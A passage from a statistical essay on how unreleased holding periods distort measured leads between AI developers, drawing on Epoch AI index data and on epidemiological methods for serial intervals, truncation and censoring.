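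The median error can be zero even if the leader's and follower's holding periods have different distributions. Lévy shows that the difference between two independent quantities is symmetric about zero if each is symmetric about the same centre. This would be true if the two holds were independent, with the leader's equally likely to be any length from 2 to 4 months and the follower's any length from 1 to 5, since both ranges are centred on 3 months. Real holds are unlikely to be symmetric, because they cannot fall below zero but can occasionally run very long.

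Statisticians call an estimate *mean-unbiased* if its average error is zero and *median-unbiased* if it is too high as often as it is too low. The distinction often matters little. Birnbaum (1964), in *Median-Unbiased Estimators*, found that the two kinds of estimate nearly agree for the parameters of three common distributions, unless the parameter values are extreme or the samples very small. This result is less reassuring for estimates of AI leads, because many rest on only one or a few comparisons and nobody knows whether holding periods follow any of these distributions.

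The condition also depends on how the analyst summarises the data. For an average of measured leads, equal mean holds are enough, even if the true lead differs from level to level. An analyst who takes the median instead needs the median error to be zero. In the example with the 11-month holds, if the true lead were always six months, the median measured lead would converge on seven months as the analyst added levels. If the true lead varies, even a median error of zero may not be enough, again because the median of a sum need not equal the sum of the medians.

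### How far a single estimate can be off

Even if the errors average zero, each one can be large. The usual measure of their spread is the standard deviation, whose square is the variance. For the difference between two holds,

Var(M − L) = Var(H_A) + Var(H_B) − 2Cov(H_A, H_B).

The variance on the left measures the spread of the error for a given true lead. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two holds tend to be long together and short together. Dividing it by the standard deviations of both holds gives the correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1.

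Suppose the length of each hold has a standard deviation of 2 months, and so a variance of 4. If the holds are independent, their covariance is zero, so the variance of the error is 8 and its standard deviation is 2.8 months. If their correlation is 0.8, their covariance is 0.8 × 2 × 2 = 3.2, so the variance of the error is 8 − 2 × 3.2 = 1.6 and its standard deviation is 1.3 months.

If the holds are independent, the error varies more than either hold does. An analyst who knew the leader's attainment date could sometimes estimate the lead more accurately by measuring the time from that date to the follower's release and subtracting the follower's mean hold. The error would then be the difference between the follower's actual hold and its mean, which has a standard deviation of 2 months. Comparing the two release dates is more accurate than this method only if the correlation between the two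 holds is above 0.5. But this method requires a reliable figure for the follower's mean hold, which outsiders do not have for any Chinese developer.

A high correlation reduces the scatter but leaves any difference in means unchanged. If the leader always holds exactly one month longer than the follower, the correlation is 1 and every measured lead is a month too short. If the leader always holds twice as long, the correlation is again 1, but the error grows with the holds. The measured lead is one month too short if the follower holds for one month, and three months too short if it holds for three.

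All these figures apply when the means, standard deviations and correlation are known. An analyst who is unsure of the distribution faces a wider range of possible errors.

### What could make holds move together

The two companies hold back models of a given level at different times, because the follower reaches that level later. The holds overlap only if the true lead is shorter than the leader's hold. If the lead is eight months and the leader holds for three, the leader releases its model five months before the follower's hold begins. A temporary event, such as a backlog at an outside tester or a rival's launch that makes everyone hurry, then changes only one of the two holds.

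Longer-lasting causes can change both developers' holds. A law might require every developer to test for a minimum time, or competition might push the whole industry towards faster releases for several years. The capability level can also be a cause, since a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws gives any company a reason to delay release, whether the company builds it this year or next. This links the holds only if the follower is about as cautious as the leader. If a rule binds only the leader, or only the leader worries about misuse, the difference between the mean holds grows instead.

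Companies may also respond to each other's release dates. Epoch AI's table gives the same release date, 5 February 2026, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. Their scores were 155.3 and 155.9, a difference well within the margin of error. The shared date is at most weak evidence of this, because companies release so many models that some dates will coincide by chance.

Two companies can release equally capable models on the same day after holding them for different lengths of time. The measured lead M is then zero, so the formula gives L = H_A − H_B, which means the company that finished first held its model longer by exactly its true lead. If one company finished three weeks before the other, its true lead would be three weeks, but the measured lead would still be zero.

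None of the documented cases includes the holding periods of two developers at the same level, so they cannot show how strong the correlation is, and the 0.8 above is only an illustration.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

Averaging reduces the scatter. If n errors are independent and each has standard deviation s, their average has standard deviation s/√n. When s is 2.8 months, averaging ten comparisons reduces the standard deviation to 0.9 months, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.3.

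Averaging does not remove a difference in mean holds, because that difference is a bias. If the leader holds for 3 months on average and the follower for 2, the overall error after averaging n comparisons, which combines the one-month bias with the remaining scatter, is √(1 + 8/n) months. That is 3 months for one comparison, 1.3 for ten and 1.04 for a hundred, so the first ten comparisons provide most of the reduction that averaging can achieve.

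Published estimates also contain fewer independent comparisons than data points. *How far behind are open models* has about 110 points, but one release often crosses several thresholds, so an unusual hold can affect several points at once. If the errors at any two points had a correlation of 0.25, averaging all 110 would reduce a 2.8-month error only to 1.4 months, the same as averaging four independent comparisons.

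Epoch AI calculates the gap for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and averages the 148 results. From 27 January until 7 April, the best open-weight model in its table was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. For each of those 70 days, Epoch AI counts back to the same date, which depends on when a closed developer released the first significantly better model. If that developer had held its model a month longer, all 70 of those gaps, nearly half of the total, would have been a month shorter.

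### Months and points

An analyst can also measure the gap in points, by comparing two developers' best public scores on a given date. Epoch AI measures the gap in both months and points, and estimates that open models trail closed ones by an average of 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Equal holding periods cancel out when the lead is measured in months, but they can leave an error in the gap in points.

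Suppose the leader's best score, counting unreleased models, rises steadily by g_A points a year, and the follower's by g_B. Outsiders see the leader's score as it was H_A ago, which is g_A H_A points below its present score. The follower's public score is likewise g_B H_B points too low. Subtracting one public score from the other gives

public gap = true gap − g_A H_A + g_B H_B.

For example, a leader improving by 15 points a year and a follower improving by 12 might both hold their models for 3 months, or a quarter of a year, before release. If the leader's best internal model scores 160 and the follower's scores 152, the true gap is 8 points. Outsiders see 160 − 3.75 = 156.25 for the leader and 152 − 3 = 149 for the follower, so the public gap is 7.25 points, which understates the true gap by 0.75 points.

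The error in points vanishes only if g_A H_A equals g_B H_B. With these rates, the follower would have to hold its models for 3.75 months when the leader holds for 3, which would make the estimated lead in months too long by 0.75 months. The holds can cancel in both units only if the two developers improve at the same rate or neither holds its models.

The rates of 15 and 12 are illustrative, but Epoch AI's table gives a rough idea of real ones. The best score among closed models rose from 150.0 (GPT-5, August 2025) to 159.4 (GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026), or about 13 points a year. The best score among open-weight models rose from 145.8 (a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, July 2025) to 151.6 (Kimi K2.6, April 2026), or about 8 points a year. Both rates cover only about nine months, and the scores have margins of error several points wide. With equal holds of 3 months, these rates would make the public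 gap a little over a point too small.

That error is small compared with an interval of 7 to 11 points, but unequal holds can cause a larger one. If the leader gains 15 points a year and holds its models for 3 months, while the follower gains 12 points a year and holds for 1 month, the public gap is 2.75 points too small.

The formula describes steady growth, but real scores rise in steps. While a company holds back one finished model, its public score is too low by the full difference between that model and its best released one. OpenAI's best public score rose by 1.6 points when it released GPT-5.5 Pro, seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro. On any day when OpenAI had GPT-5.5 Pro but had not released it, its public score was 1.6 points too low, whether the release was a day or a month away.

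Converting a published gap from months to points, or back, also requires the same definition of catching up in both units. Dividing Epoch AI's 8-point gap by its four-month gap gives 24 points a year, far faster than the best closed models improved. This is because, in the four-month estimate, an open model is considered level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resampled datasets. If the open model's own score has to be higher, the gap grows to six months, and the rate falls to 16 points a year.

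## Errors from choosing the leader, or a group's first model, by release date

Equal mean holds make measured leads correct on average only if the analyst chooses which two developers to compare, and which date to subtract from which, before looking at the release dates. Analysts often use the release dates to make these choices. They call the company that releases first "the leader", and they date a country's first model by whichever of its companies releases first. Both practices can bias an estimate even if every developer's holds follow the same distribution.

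### When the first to release counts as the leader

Suppose the leader reaches a level on 1 January and the follower reaches it on 1 February, so the true lead is one month. The leader holds its model for four months and releases it on 1 May. The follower holds its model for one month and releases it on 1 March. The leader's lead measured by release dates is 1 − 4 + 1 = −2 months, but an outsider who sees only those dates mistakes the follower for the leader and records a lead of +2 months.

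The *reported lead* is the time between the two releases, credited to whichever company released first. It equals |M|, the absolute value of the measured lead, so it is never negative. If the order of release reverses the order of attainment, a hold difference that should lower the average raises it instead, and the errors no longer cancel.

How much this matters depends on how the holds vary. The simplest case to calculate is the *exponential distribution*, in which the chance that a hold lasts longer than t is e^(−t/m), where m is the mean hold. With this distribution, the expected remaining hold is always m, however long a company has already held its model. If the two companies' holds are independent and both exponential with mean m, the result follows in four steps.

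1. The follower can release first only if the leader is still holding its model when the follower attains the level. The chance of this is e^(−L/m).
2. From that day, the leader's remaining hold and the follower's whole hold have the same distribution, so either company is equally likely to release first. The chance of naming the wrong leader is therefore ½e^(−L/m).
3. If the follower releases first, the leader's release comes another m later on average. The measured lead in these cases averages −m and the reported lead +m, a difference of 2m.
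4. The measured lead, with its sign, averages L because the mean holds are equal. The mean reported lead is therefore L + 2m × ½e^(−L/m) = L + m e^(−L/m).

The table gives the results for a mean hold of two months.

| True lead | Mean reported lead | Chance of naming the wrong leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.2 months | 30% |
| 2 months | 2.7 months | 18% |
| 4 months | 4.3 months | 7% |
| 7 months | 7.06 months | 1.5% |

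On average, the reported lead is more than double a true lead of one month, but only about eight days longer than a true lead of four months and two days longer than one of seven. Epoch AI estimates a gap of four months between open and closed models in early 2026, and an average gap of seven months between Chinese and American models since 2023. The error is negligible for leads of that length, but it matters for companies that are nearly tied, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If two companies always reached each level on the same day, the average reported lead would still be two months.

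### How far the result depends on the assumptions

Nobody has shown that holding periods follow an exponential distribution, which unrealistically makes very short holds the most common. The results change little with a different shape. The difference between two independent exponential holds, each averaging two months, has a standard deviation of 2.8 months. If that difference instead followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, true leads of one, four and seven months would be reported as 2.4, 4.2 and 7.01 months on average, and the chances of naming the wrong leader would be 36%, 8% and 0.7%.

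The spread of the holds matters more than the shape of their distribution. If both companies must test for at least a month, that month cancels out, and m in the formulas is the mean of any time they add. If the added time averages one month, the mean hold is still two months, but a true lead of one month is reported as 1.4 months on average, and the order is wrong 18% of the time. Correlation between the two holds has a similar effect. In the bell-curve version, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the mean reported lead from 2.4 months to 1.3 and the chance of a wrong order from 36% to 21%.

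If the leader usually holds its models longer than the follower does, the release order is wrong more often. Suppose the leader's holds average three months, the follower's average one month, and the true lead is again one month. The follower releases first 54% of the time. The mean reported lead is 2.2 months, the same as when both companies hold for two months on average, so a reader could not tell from the mean alone that more than half of the reports name the wrong company as the leader.

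With a true lead of four months and the same unequal holds, the measured lead averages only two months, because the leader holds its models longer. Dropping the minus signs raises the average to 3.2 months, which is closer to the true lead only because the second error partly offsets the first.

Being first to release is even less informative about who leads when there are several companies. If four companies reach a capability level on the same day and hold their models for independent periods, each has a 25% chance of releasing first. With a mean hold of two months, the second release follows the first by two thirds of a month on average, which an outsider would see as a narrow lead even though the companies are tied.

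### Close races at the top of the index

In July 2026 Epoch AI published an analysis of how long each model had held the top score on its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held it for 352 days, and the 17 models that led after it held it for a median of about seven weeks.

Each of these periods runs from one release to the next, so all of them are positive. Epoch AI includes only models that beat every previously released model at release. If a company finishes a model first but releases it after a rival's better one, that model never appears in the list, even if it had been the best in the world for a month.

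GPT-4 is a safe choice as the first leading model. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. For the order to be wrong, Anthropic would have had to keep a GPT-4-level model unreleased for about a year and a half.

A seven-week lead is much less secure. If that were the true lead between two companies, and their holding periods were exponential with a mean of two months, the chance of a wrong order would be 22%. Three of the six longest periods ended when OpenAI overtook its own model: o1 replaced o1-mini, GPT-5 replaced o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5. These periods measure how often OpenAI released better models, not how far it was ahead of other companies. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, and notes that several periods would be longer if it required a statistically significant difference.

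Level 161 shows how little the order of release can establish about which developer was ahead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 in this table and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0. (GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in the earlier table, because Epoch AI refits the index when it adds benchmarks and models.) OpenAI announced the release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, and according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 and the Pro version were in the API a day later. Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Measured by general release, OpenAI led by 47 days.

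But Anthropic had opened Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company developed the Fable models to release "Mythos-level capabilities more broadly". If Mythos Preview was as capable as Fable 5 and the limited launch counts as a release, Anthropic led by 16 days.

Neither count shows who reached the level first. Anthropic's employees had an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, 58 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. If that version was already at level 161, OpenAI was first only if it had held a model at that level for more than 58 days. The chance of that is 39% if hold lengths are exponentially distributed with a mean of two months. If Anthropic reached the level only on the day of Mythos Preview's limited launch, OpenAI was first if its hold was longer than 16 days, and the chance rises to 77%.

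An analyst can avoid the upward bias in averages by choosing the two developers beforehand and keeping the sign of the difference. For example, the analyst could subtract OpenAI's release date from Anthropic's at every level, which gives a negative number wherever Anthropic released first. If both developers have the same mean holding period, the average of these signed figures equals OpenAI's average true lead over Anthropic. Keeping the sign doesn't make any single comparison more accurate, and the order at level 161 would still be unknown.

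### When a group takes the date of its first release

Comparisons between countries, or between open and closed models, usually decide in advance which group leads. Epoch AI, for instance, dates each country's progress by its best released model, and has found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. When gaps are several months long, the comparison is unlikely to name the wrong country as leader, but a different error arises because each group has several chances to release early.

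Suppose one American company reaches a level on 1 January and holds its model for five months. A second reaches the same level on 1 February and releases its model on 1 March. The hold for American companies as a group is then two months, because the group's first release came two months after the first company reached the level, even though that company held its model for five months and the second held its model for one.

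A group's hold enters the formula just as a single company's does, but it tends to be shorter than its members' holds, and more so in a larger group. If n companies attain a level together and hold independently, the chance that none of them has released after time t is

e^(−t/m) × e^(−t/m) × … = e^(−nt/m),

which is the exponential distribution with mean m/n. Four companies whose holds average two months will therefore produce their first release after half a month on average. (Kenah, Lipsitch and Robins (2006), in *Generation interval contraction and epidemic data analysis*, use the same reasoning for the time until the first of several infected people infects someone.)

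If the leading group has n_A companies and the following group has n_B, the mean error in the measured lead is

m/n_B − m/n_A.

The table shows this error for a mean hold of two months. A plus sign means that the measured lead is too long.

| Companies in the leading group | One follower | Two followers | Five followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.0 month | −1.6 months |
| 2 | +1.0 month | 0 | −0.6 months |
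| 4 | +1.5 months | +0.5 months | −0.1 months |

With four leading companies and one follower, the lead looks 1.5 months too long, because the leaders' first release comes after 0.5 months and the follower's after 2 months. With two leaders and five followers, the lead looks 0.6 months too short.

This error stays the same size as the true lead grows, whereas the error from naming the leader by release order shrinks. The error here is 1.5 months whether the leaders are two months ahead or twenty. It cannot exceed m, the mean hold of a single company, because a group's mean hold is between zero and m.

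A change in the number of companies can also create a false trend. If the number of followers grows from one to five over a few years while the number of leaders stays at two, the error falls from +1.0 to −0.6 months. The measured lead then shrinks by 1.6 months even if the time between the two groups' first attainments has not changed.

### Staggered attainment and shared delays

These figures are upper limits in a sense, because they assume that all the companies in a group attain the level on the same day. A company that arrives late has less chance of releasing first. With two companies, the second of which attains the level d months after the first, the group's mean hold is

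m − (m/2)e^(−d/m).

For m = 2, this is 1 month if they arrive together, 1.4 months if the second arrives one month later, and 1.9 months if it arrives four months later, by which point the second company hardly affects the result.

Real companies do arrive at different times. In Epoch AI's table, these are the first releases at level 150 or above:

- United States: OpenAI on 7 August 2025, Google on 18 November, Anthropic on 5 February 2026 and Meta on 8 April
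- China: Z.ai on 7 April 2026, Moonshot on 20 April and Alibaba on 19 May

The measured lead between the countries is eight months, from OpenAI's release to Z.ai's. OpenAI released more than three months before the next company, while the three Chinese companies released within six weeks of one another. An estimate based only on the number of companies, four American and three Chinese, ignores this difference in spacing and would put the measured lead at about 0.2 months too long.

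A rough estimate can assume that the companies reached the level at the same intervals as they released their models, and that every hold is exponentially distributed with a mean of two months. The chance that a group has released nothing by a given day is the product of the chances that each company already at the level is still holding its model. Adding up these chances over time gives a mean group hold of 1.8 months for the United States and 1.1 for China. The eight-month lead would then be about 0.7 months too short, so staggering has changed both the size and the direction of the error.

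This estimate uses release intervals in place of the unknown attainment intervals, so it illustrates the effect but isn't suitable as a correction. It does not depend much on which companies are included. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro narrowly missed the level, with scores of 149.6 and 149.7. If both counted, the error would be 0.8 months instead of 0.7.

Delays shared by all the members of a group also weaken the effect. Suppose half of every company's average two-month hold comes from a cause its whole group shares, such as a common testing rule, and the other half varies independently. Four companies then produce their first release after 1 + ¼ = 1.25 months on average, and a single follower after 2. The error is 0.75 months, half of what it was with fully independent holds. If all the companies held for the same time, the number of companies would make no difference.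 The effect depends on the correlation between holds within the same group, not between leaders and followers.

An analyst can avoid the problem by comparing one named company from each group, provided the choice does not depend on who released first at the level being compared. OpenAI and Moonshot are a fair pair if the analyst picked them before looking at release dates for level 150. If the analyst picked OpenAI because it released first, the comparison has the same bias as one between groups.

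### Is the order of release what matters?

One might object that choosing by release date is not an error, because customers can't use a model that a company keeps to itself. For them, the company that released first was ahead in the only sense that matters, and the gap between release dates measures its lead without any correction for holds. The number of companies also makes a real difference to them, because four companies with independent holds bring a capability to the public sooner than one would.

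This is a sound answer to a question about availability, but a lead in AI development is a different quantity. A government needs attainment dates to estimate how soon a rival country could build a model as good as its own, and so does anyone asking which company could first use such a model in its own research. In the example with the one-month lead, the second company's customers got the capability two months earlier, even though that company was a month behind in building it.

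An average of reported leads is easy to misread, even as a measure of availability. If two equally advanced companies take turns releasing first, the reported lead may average two months, but a customer who stays with one company gets no earlier access on average than a customer who stays with the other.

A capability can also begin to affect outsiders before general release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners had been using the model to find and fix flaws before its public release. It began to affect those partners when they got access, and the people who use their software when the fixes arrived.

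## Samples cut off by date, and what epidemiology learned about them

Release dates can also determine which capability levels an analyst compares. A level enters the data only when the follower releases a model that reaches it, so recent samples contain too many levels with short leads and short holds by the follower. Measured leads can then be wrong on average even if both developers' holds follow the same distribution. Epidemiologists have studied this problem closely because they use the same formula in their work on how diseases spread.

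### Infections and symptoms

When one person infects another, epidemiologists call the time between the two infections the *generation interval*, G. People rarely know exactly when they caught a disease, but they usually know when they fell ill. Researchers therefore often measure the *serial interval*, S, the time between the first symptoms of the two patients. Each patient also has an *incubation period*, I, which runs from infection to first symptoms. If patient 1 infects patient 2,

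S = G − I_1 + I_2.

This is the formula M = L − H_A + H_B with different names.

| Infectious disease | AI development |
|---|---|
| Infection | Attainment |
| First symptoms | Release |
| Incubation period | Hold |
| Generation interval | True lead |
| Serial interval | Measured lead |

Park, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Forward-looking serial intervals correctly link epidemic growth to reproduction numbers*, credit earlier studies with finding that serial and generation intervals often have the same mean but that serial intervals vary more. One of those studies is the published version of Svensson's (2005) *A note on generation times in epidemic models*. The means agree if both patients' incubation periods follow the same distribution, which is another case of average cancellation. In every model that Britton and Scalia Tomba checked, the serial interval varied at least as much as the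 generation interval.

Exact cancellation would require more, namely that everyone has the same incubation period. Kenah (2011), in *Nonparametric survival analysis of epidemic data*, points out that common methods implicitly assume this when they use serial intervals in place of generation intervals.

If two companies' holds have the same mean, they cancel out in the average measured lead, but not necessarily in its quantiles (such as the length that 90% of leads stay below). Epidemiologists face the same limit. According to *Semi-Parametric Estimation of Incubation and Generation Times by Means of Laguerre Polynomials* (Kreiss and Van Keilegom, 2021), researchers can use serial intervals to estimate the mean generation interval, but not its quantiles. For example, suppose the true lead is always six months and both companies' holds are independent and exponentially distributed with a mean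 of two months. The measured lead still averages six months, but 18% of measured leads are shorter than four months.

### Why recent cases have short delays

Even the means differ if researchers select patients by the date of their symptoms while an epidemic is growing. Suppose infections double every week, and half of all patients fall ill one week after infection and the other half after two. Twice as many people caught the disease one week ago as two weeks ago, so two thirds of today's new patients had the one-week incubation period. Their mean incubation period is 1.33 weeks, compared with 1.5 weeks for everyone who catches the disease.

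Park and colleagues give the general rule. If infections grow at rate r, fewer people caught the disease t days ago than today, by a factor of e^(−rt). Among people who fall ill on the same day, an incubation period of length t is therefore rarer by that factor. If incubation periods are exponentially distributed with mean m, the two factors multiply to

e^(−t/m) × e^(−rt) = e^(−(1/m + r)t),

which is again an exponential distribution, with mean

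1/(1/m + r) = m/(1 + rm).

For AI developers, r is the growth rate of the number of capability levels they attain each month. If that number doubles every six months, r is 0.116 per month. At that rate, if the mean hold is two months, the holds that end in a given month average 2/1.23 = 1.6 months.

The direction of the error depends on whose release date the analyst uses to select the levels. If the analyst takes all the levels at which the leader released a model in a given month, the leader's holds average 1.6 months and the follower's still average 2, so the measured lead is 0.4 months too long. If the analyst selects by the follower's release date, the follower's holds are shorter instead, and the measured lead is 0.4 months too short. Selecting by the follower's date also favours levels with short true leads, for the same reason that it favours short holds.

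This kind of selection has distorted estimates in real epidemics. Park and colleagues reanalysed 468 Covid-19 transmissions that Chinese authorities reported outside Hubei province between 21 January and 8 February 2020. Pooling all of them, as in the original analysis, gave a mean serial interval of about four days and an estimate that each patient infected 1.3 others. When Park and colleagues used only transmissions in which the first patient fell ill by 17 January, they estimated that each patient infected 2.6 others if cases doubled every eight days, or 3.4 if cases doubled every six. Control measures probably also shortened the intervals as the outbreak went on, so not all of the difference came from selection.

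A large sample does not solve the problem. Britton and Scalia Tomba simulated an outbreak resembling the 2014 West African Ebola epidemic, with a true mean generation interval of 15 days. In each simulation, they took 500 of the first 4,500 reported patients and traced each one back to the person who infected them. The intervals averaged 12.6 days, as the theory predicts.

The effect on AI leads is probably smaller. On an index that rises steadily, developers pass equally spaced levels at a constant rate, so r is zero and selecting by date does not favour short holds. The rate can grow if an analyst pools many benchmarks and keeps adding new ones, but a doubling every six months would be fast. If developers reach the top scores on old benchmarks and nobody adds new ones, the rate falls, r is negative, and the errors change direction.

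Advice from epidemiology does not always apply here either. Park and colleagues recommend grouping serial intervals by the date the first patient fell ill. This gives the right interval for calculating how many people each patient infects, but while an epidemic is growing, its mean is usually longer than the mean generation interval. An analyst who followed this advice to estimate the mean true lead would get a figure that is too long, like the 0.4 months above.

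### Levels missing from today's data

The present date cuts off a sample even if the number of levels is not growing. If the follower has reached a level but not yet released a model at it, outsiders cannot yet record a measured lead. In the Ebola simulations, when the authorities knew of 4,500 cases, about 1,900 more people had already caught the disease.

Charniga, Park and colleagues call this *right truncation* in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024). Researchers usually learn about a patient only after symptoms appear, so the longest recent incubation periods are missing from their data. Researchers who ignore this underestimate the mean incubation period.

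Suppose the follower attained a level two months ago and its holds are exponentially distributed with a mean of two months. The chance that it has already released a model at that level is 63.2%. If it has not, its expected remaining hold is still two months, so its whole hold will average four. The mean over both possibilities must be two months. If x is the mean hold in the cases that outsiders can see,

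0.632x + 0.368 × 4 = 2,

which gives x = 0.84 months. If the leader's holds also average two months, the visible measured leads are about 1.2 months too short on average.

The table shows how the error shrinks with time.

| Time since the follower attained the level | Chance that it has released | Mean hold among visible cases | Mean error in the measured lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 39% | 0.5 months | −1.5 months |
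| 2 months | 63% | 0.8 months | −1.2 months |
| 4 months | 86% | 1.4 months | −0.6 months |
| 6 months | 95% | 1.7 months | −0.3 months |
| 12 months | 99.8% | 2.0 months | −0.03 months |

The error falls mainly on the newest levels, so including older ones reduces the average error. If the follower attains levels at a steady rate, the average measured lead is 0.4 months too short for the levels it attained in the past year, and 0.2 months too short for those of the past two years. An analyst who plots leads against capability level could still see the lead shrink at the highest levels even if the true lead has not changed.

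Some levels are missing because the follower has not attained them at all, so truncation can shorten a measured lead even when neither company holds its models. Suppose that neither does, and that the true lead is four months at half of the levels and eight months at the other half. Of the levels that the leader reached six months ago, the follower has matched only those with a four-month lead. The visible leads are therefore all four months, while the true average is six.

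An analyst of AI releases has one advantage over an epidemiologist, who has no list of the people who will fall ill next week. The leader's release is public whether or not the follower has matched it. In Epoch AI's table, closed models had passed level 155 by 5 February 2026, but on 28 May the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, was still at 151.6. The measured lead at level 155 would therefore be at least 112 days.

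Charniga and colleagues call an interval like this *right-censored*, because researchers know how long it has lasted so far but not when it will end. They warn that leaving such intervals out has the same effect as truncation. The 112 days are a minimum, so an analyst should keep level 155 in the sample and record its lead as at least 112 days.

### Choosing old levels, waiting or modelling the cut-off

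An analyst can avoid most of the problem by choosing a fixed grid of levels that both developers passed some time ago, for example every five points from 130 to 145 on an index. *How far behind are open models* sets its benchmark thresholds on a grid like this. With a fixed grid, each level counts once, however many models the companies release. But a grid that extends to the follower's best public score is still biased at the top, since the highest level is included only because the follower has already released a model that reached it. Stopping the grid lower reduces this bias but leaves out the most recent information.

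An analyst can keep the newer levels by waiting for the pending releases, but this can take a long time. The six months in the table start on the day the follower attains the level, a date outsiders do not know. They have to count from the leader's release, so the wait must also cover the lead. If the true lead is eight months and both companies' holds are exponential with a mean of two months, 95% of the follower's releases come within 12.6 months of the leader's, compared with 8.6 months if the true lead is four months. An analyst who waits 12.6 months gets a nearly complete sample, but it describes the race as it stood about a year earlier.

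Statistical methods can use the pending levels immediately. For right-censored intervals, Charniga and colleagues suggest survival analysis methods, including the *Kaplan–Meier* method, which estimates the share of intervals that last longer than any given time. At each time, it counts only the intervals that researchers have followed for at least that long.

Suppose the follower has matched the leader at three levels, with measured leads of 4, 6 and 8 months. Two more levels are pending, and the leader passed them 5 and 7 months ago. The average of the finished leads is six months. The Kaplan–Meier calculation includes all five levels:

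1. At 4 months, the follower has matched one level of the five. The estimated share of leads longer than 4 months is 4/5, or 80%.
2. The level that has been pending for 5 months then drops out of the count, leaving three. At 6 months, the follower matches one of these, so the share falls to 80% × 2/3 = 53%.
3. The level that has been pending for 7 months drops out next. At 8 months, the follower matches the only level left, and the share falls to zero.

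The mean lead is the sum of each stretch of time multiplied by the share of leads that last through it: 4 × 1 + 2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.533 = 6.7 months. Including the pending levels raises the estimate by 0.7 months.

This result assumes that the pending levels are otherwise like the finished ones. If the follower has recently fallen further behind, the pending levels will have longer leads than the method predicts, and the estimate of 6.7 months will be too low. The method estimates the average measured lead, so any difference between the two companies' mean holds remains in the estimate.

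Correcting the holds themselves is harder. To adjust for truncation, epidemiologists divide the probability of each observed delay by the probability of any delay short enough for them to have seen it. For AI models, this requires attainment dates, which outsiders lack, and many cases. Among levels that the follower attained two months ago, the visible holds average 0.84 months if the mean of all holds is two months and 0.92 months if it is four. The difference is only two and a half days, so an analyst would need about 190 independent cases to separate the two possibilities by two standard errors. Older levels are more informative because more of the long holds have ended.

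Charniga and colleagues advise against adjusting for truncation and the effects of growth at the same time, because doing both overestimates the mean delay. Even the truncation method they recommend estimated the mean poorly in simulations that combined very rapid growth with long delays.

Where the algebra is too hard, Britton and Scalia Tomba suggest simulation to check how well an estimation method performs. An analyst of AI leads could simulate two companies with a known true lead and assumed holds, apply the rule used to select the real data, and compare the measured lead with the true one. The result would depend on the assumed holds, but it would show whether the selection rule causes a large error.

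For an estimate of the current lead, it is usually best to keep the pending levels in the sample as minimums. A grid of older levels is safer for measuring how the lead changed in the past. With only a few levels, an analyst can report the finished leads and list the pending ones beside them, since a fitted model would add little.

### Where the parallel stops

Epidemiologists can often establish who infected whom by tracing a patient's contacts. If the person infected falls ill before the person who infected them, the serial interval is negative, and researchers keep the negative value in the data. An outsider who sees one company release a model before another has no similar record of which company reached a given capability level first.

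The causal link between infections also affects the generation interval. Kenah and colleagues prove that this interval is shorter on average when several infected people could infect the same person. A company can reach a capability level through its own work, so having several leaders does not bring forward the date it gets there in the same way.

People who never develop symptoms have no serial interval, and Lv, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Infectious Disease Horizon in Emerging Infectious Diseases*, count only pairs in which both people eventually fall ill. A model that a company never releases leaves no such permanent gap, because any equally good release ends the hold on that level of capability. Most missing levels therefore enter the data eventually, so waiting fixes the problem more completely for leads than for infections.

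Epidemiologists can also work with hundreds or thousands of infections, while the leading AI companies each release only a few models a year. In a sample of five or ten levels, one unusual holding period can distort the estimate more than truncation does.

Finally, a company decides when to release a model, and it can bring the date forward or delay it because of what a rival has just done. Patients do not choose when their symptoms begin, and the standard results treat incubation periods as a feature of the disease, with the same distribution for the person who passes it on and the person who catches it.

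## Holding periods that depend on the size of the lead

The calculations so far assume that the length of a hold doesn't depend on how far ahead the developer is. But a company choosing its release date will probably consider how close its rivals are. If leaders wait longer when they are further ahead, the error in a measured lead changes with the size of the lead.

### Why a larger lead could mean a longer hold

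The argument has four steps.

1. Waiting has benefits. The developer can test and improve its model, and rivals cannot learn from it. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, which argues for early release, concedes that rivals can use a public model to automate their own research or train on its outputs, and so catch up.
2. Waiting also has costs. One of them is that a rival may release an equally good model first and win the customers.
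3. The risk of losing that race in the next month is small if the nearest rival is ten months behind, and large if it is one month behind.
4. A leader that weighs benefits against costs will therefore wait longer when its lead is larger.

Suppose the first month of waiting is worth 10 units to the leader, the second 8, the third 6 and the fourth 4, while each month costs 5 units in lost sales. With no close rival, the leader waits three months, because the fourth is worth less than it costs. If a close rival raises the cost of each month to 9, the leader waits only one.

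A lead can also increase the benefit of waiting. Commey points out that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a comparable capability. A company that holds back a dangerous model therefore gains little time if a rival will release a similar one next month. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of release decisions, compares public release with giving the newest model to defenders first. It finds that the benefit depends on the gap between the defenders' model and the attackers', not on how capable the newest model is. Both works are about which release policy is best for society, so they explain why a cautious leader might wait but don't provide evidence that leaders do.

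### The formula with k

The simplest way to write this is to let the leader's hold be a fixed time, h, plus a share, k, of the true lead:

H_A = h + kL.

The fixed time covers work such as testing, which takes equally long whatever the lead. Substituting this into M = L − H_A + H_B gives

M = L − (h + kL) + H_B = (1 − k)L + H_B − h.

The table shows the result if h is 1 month, k is 0.3 and the follower always holds for 2 months. These values are illustrative.

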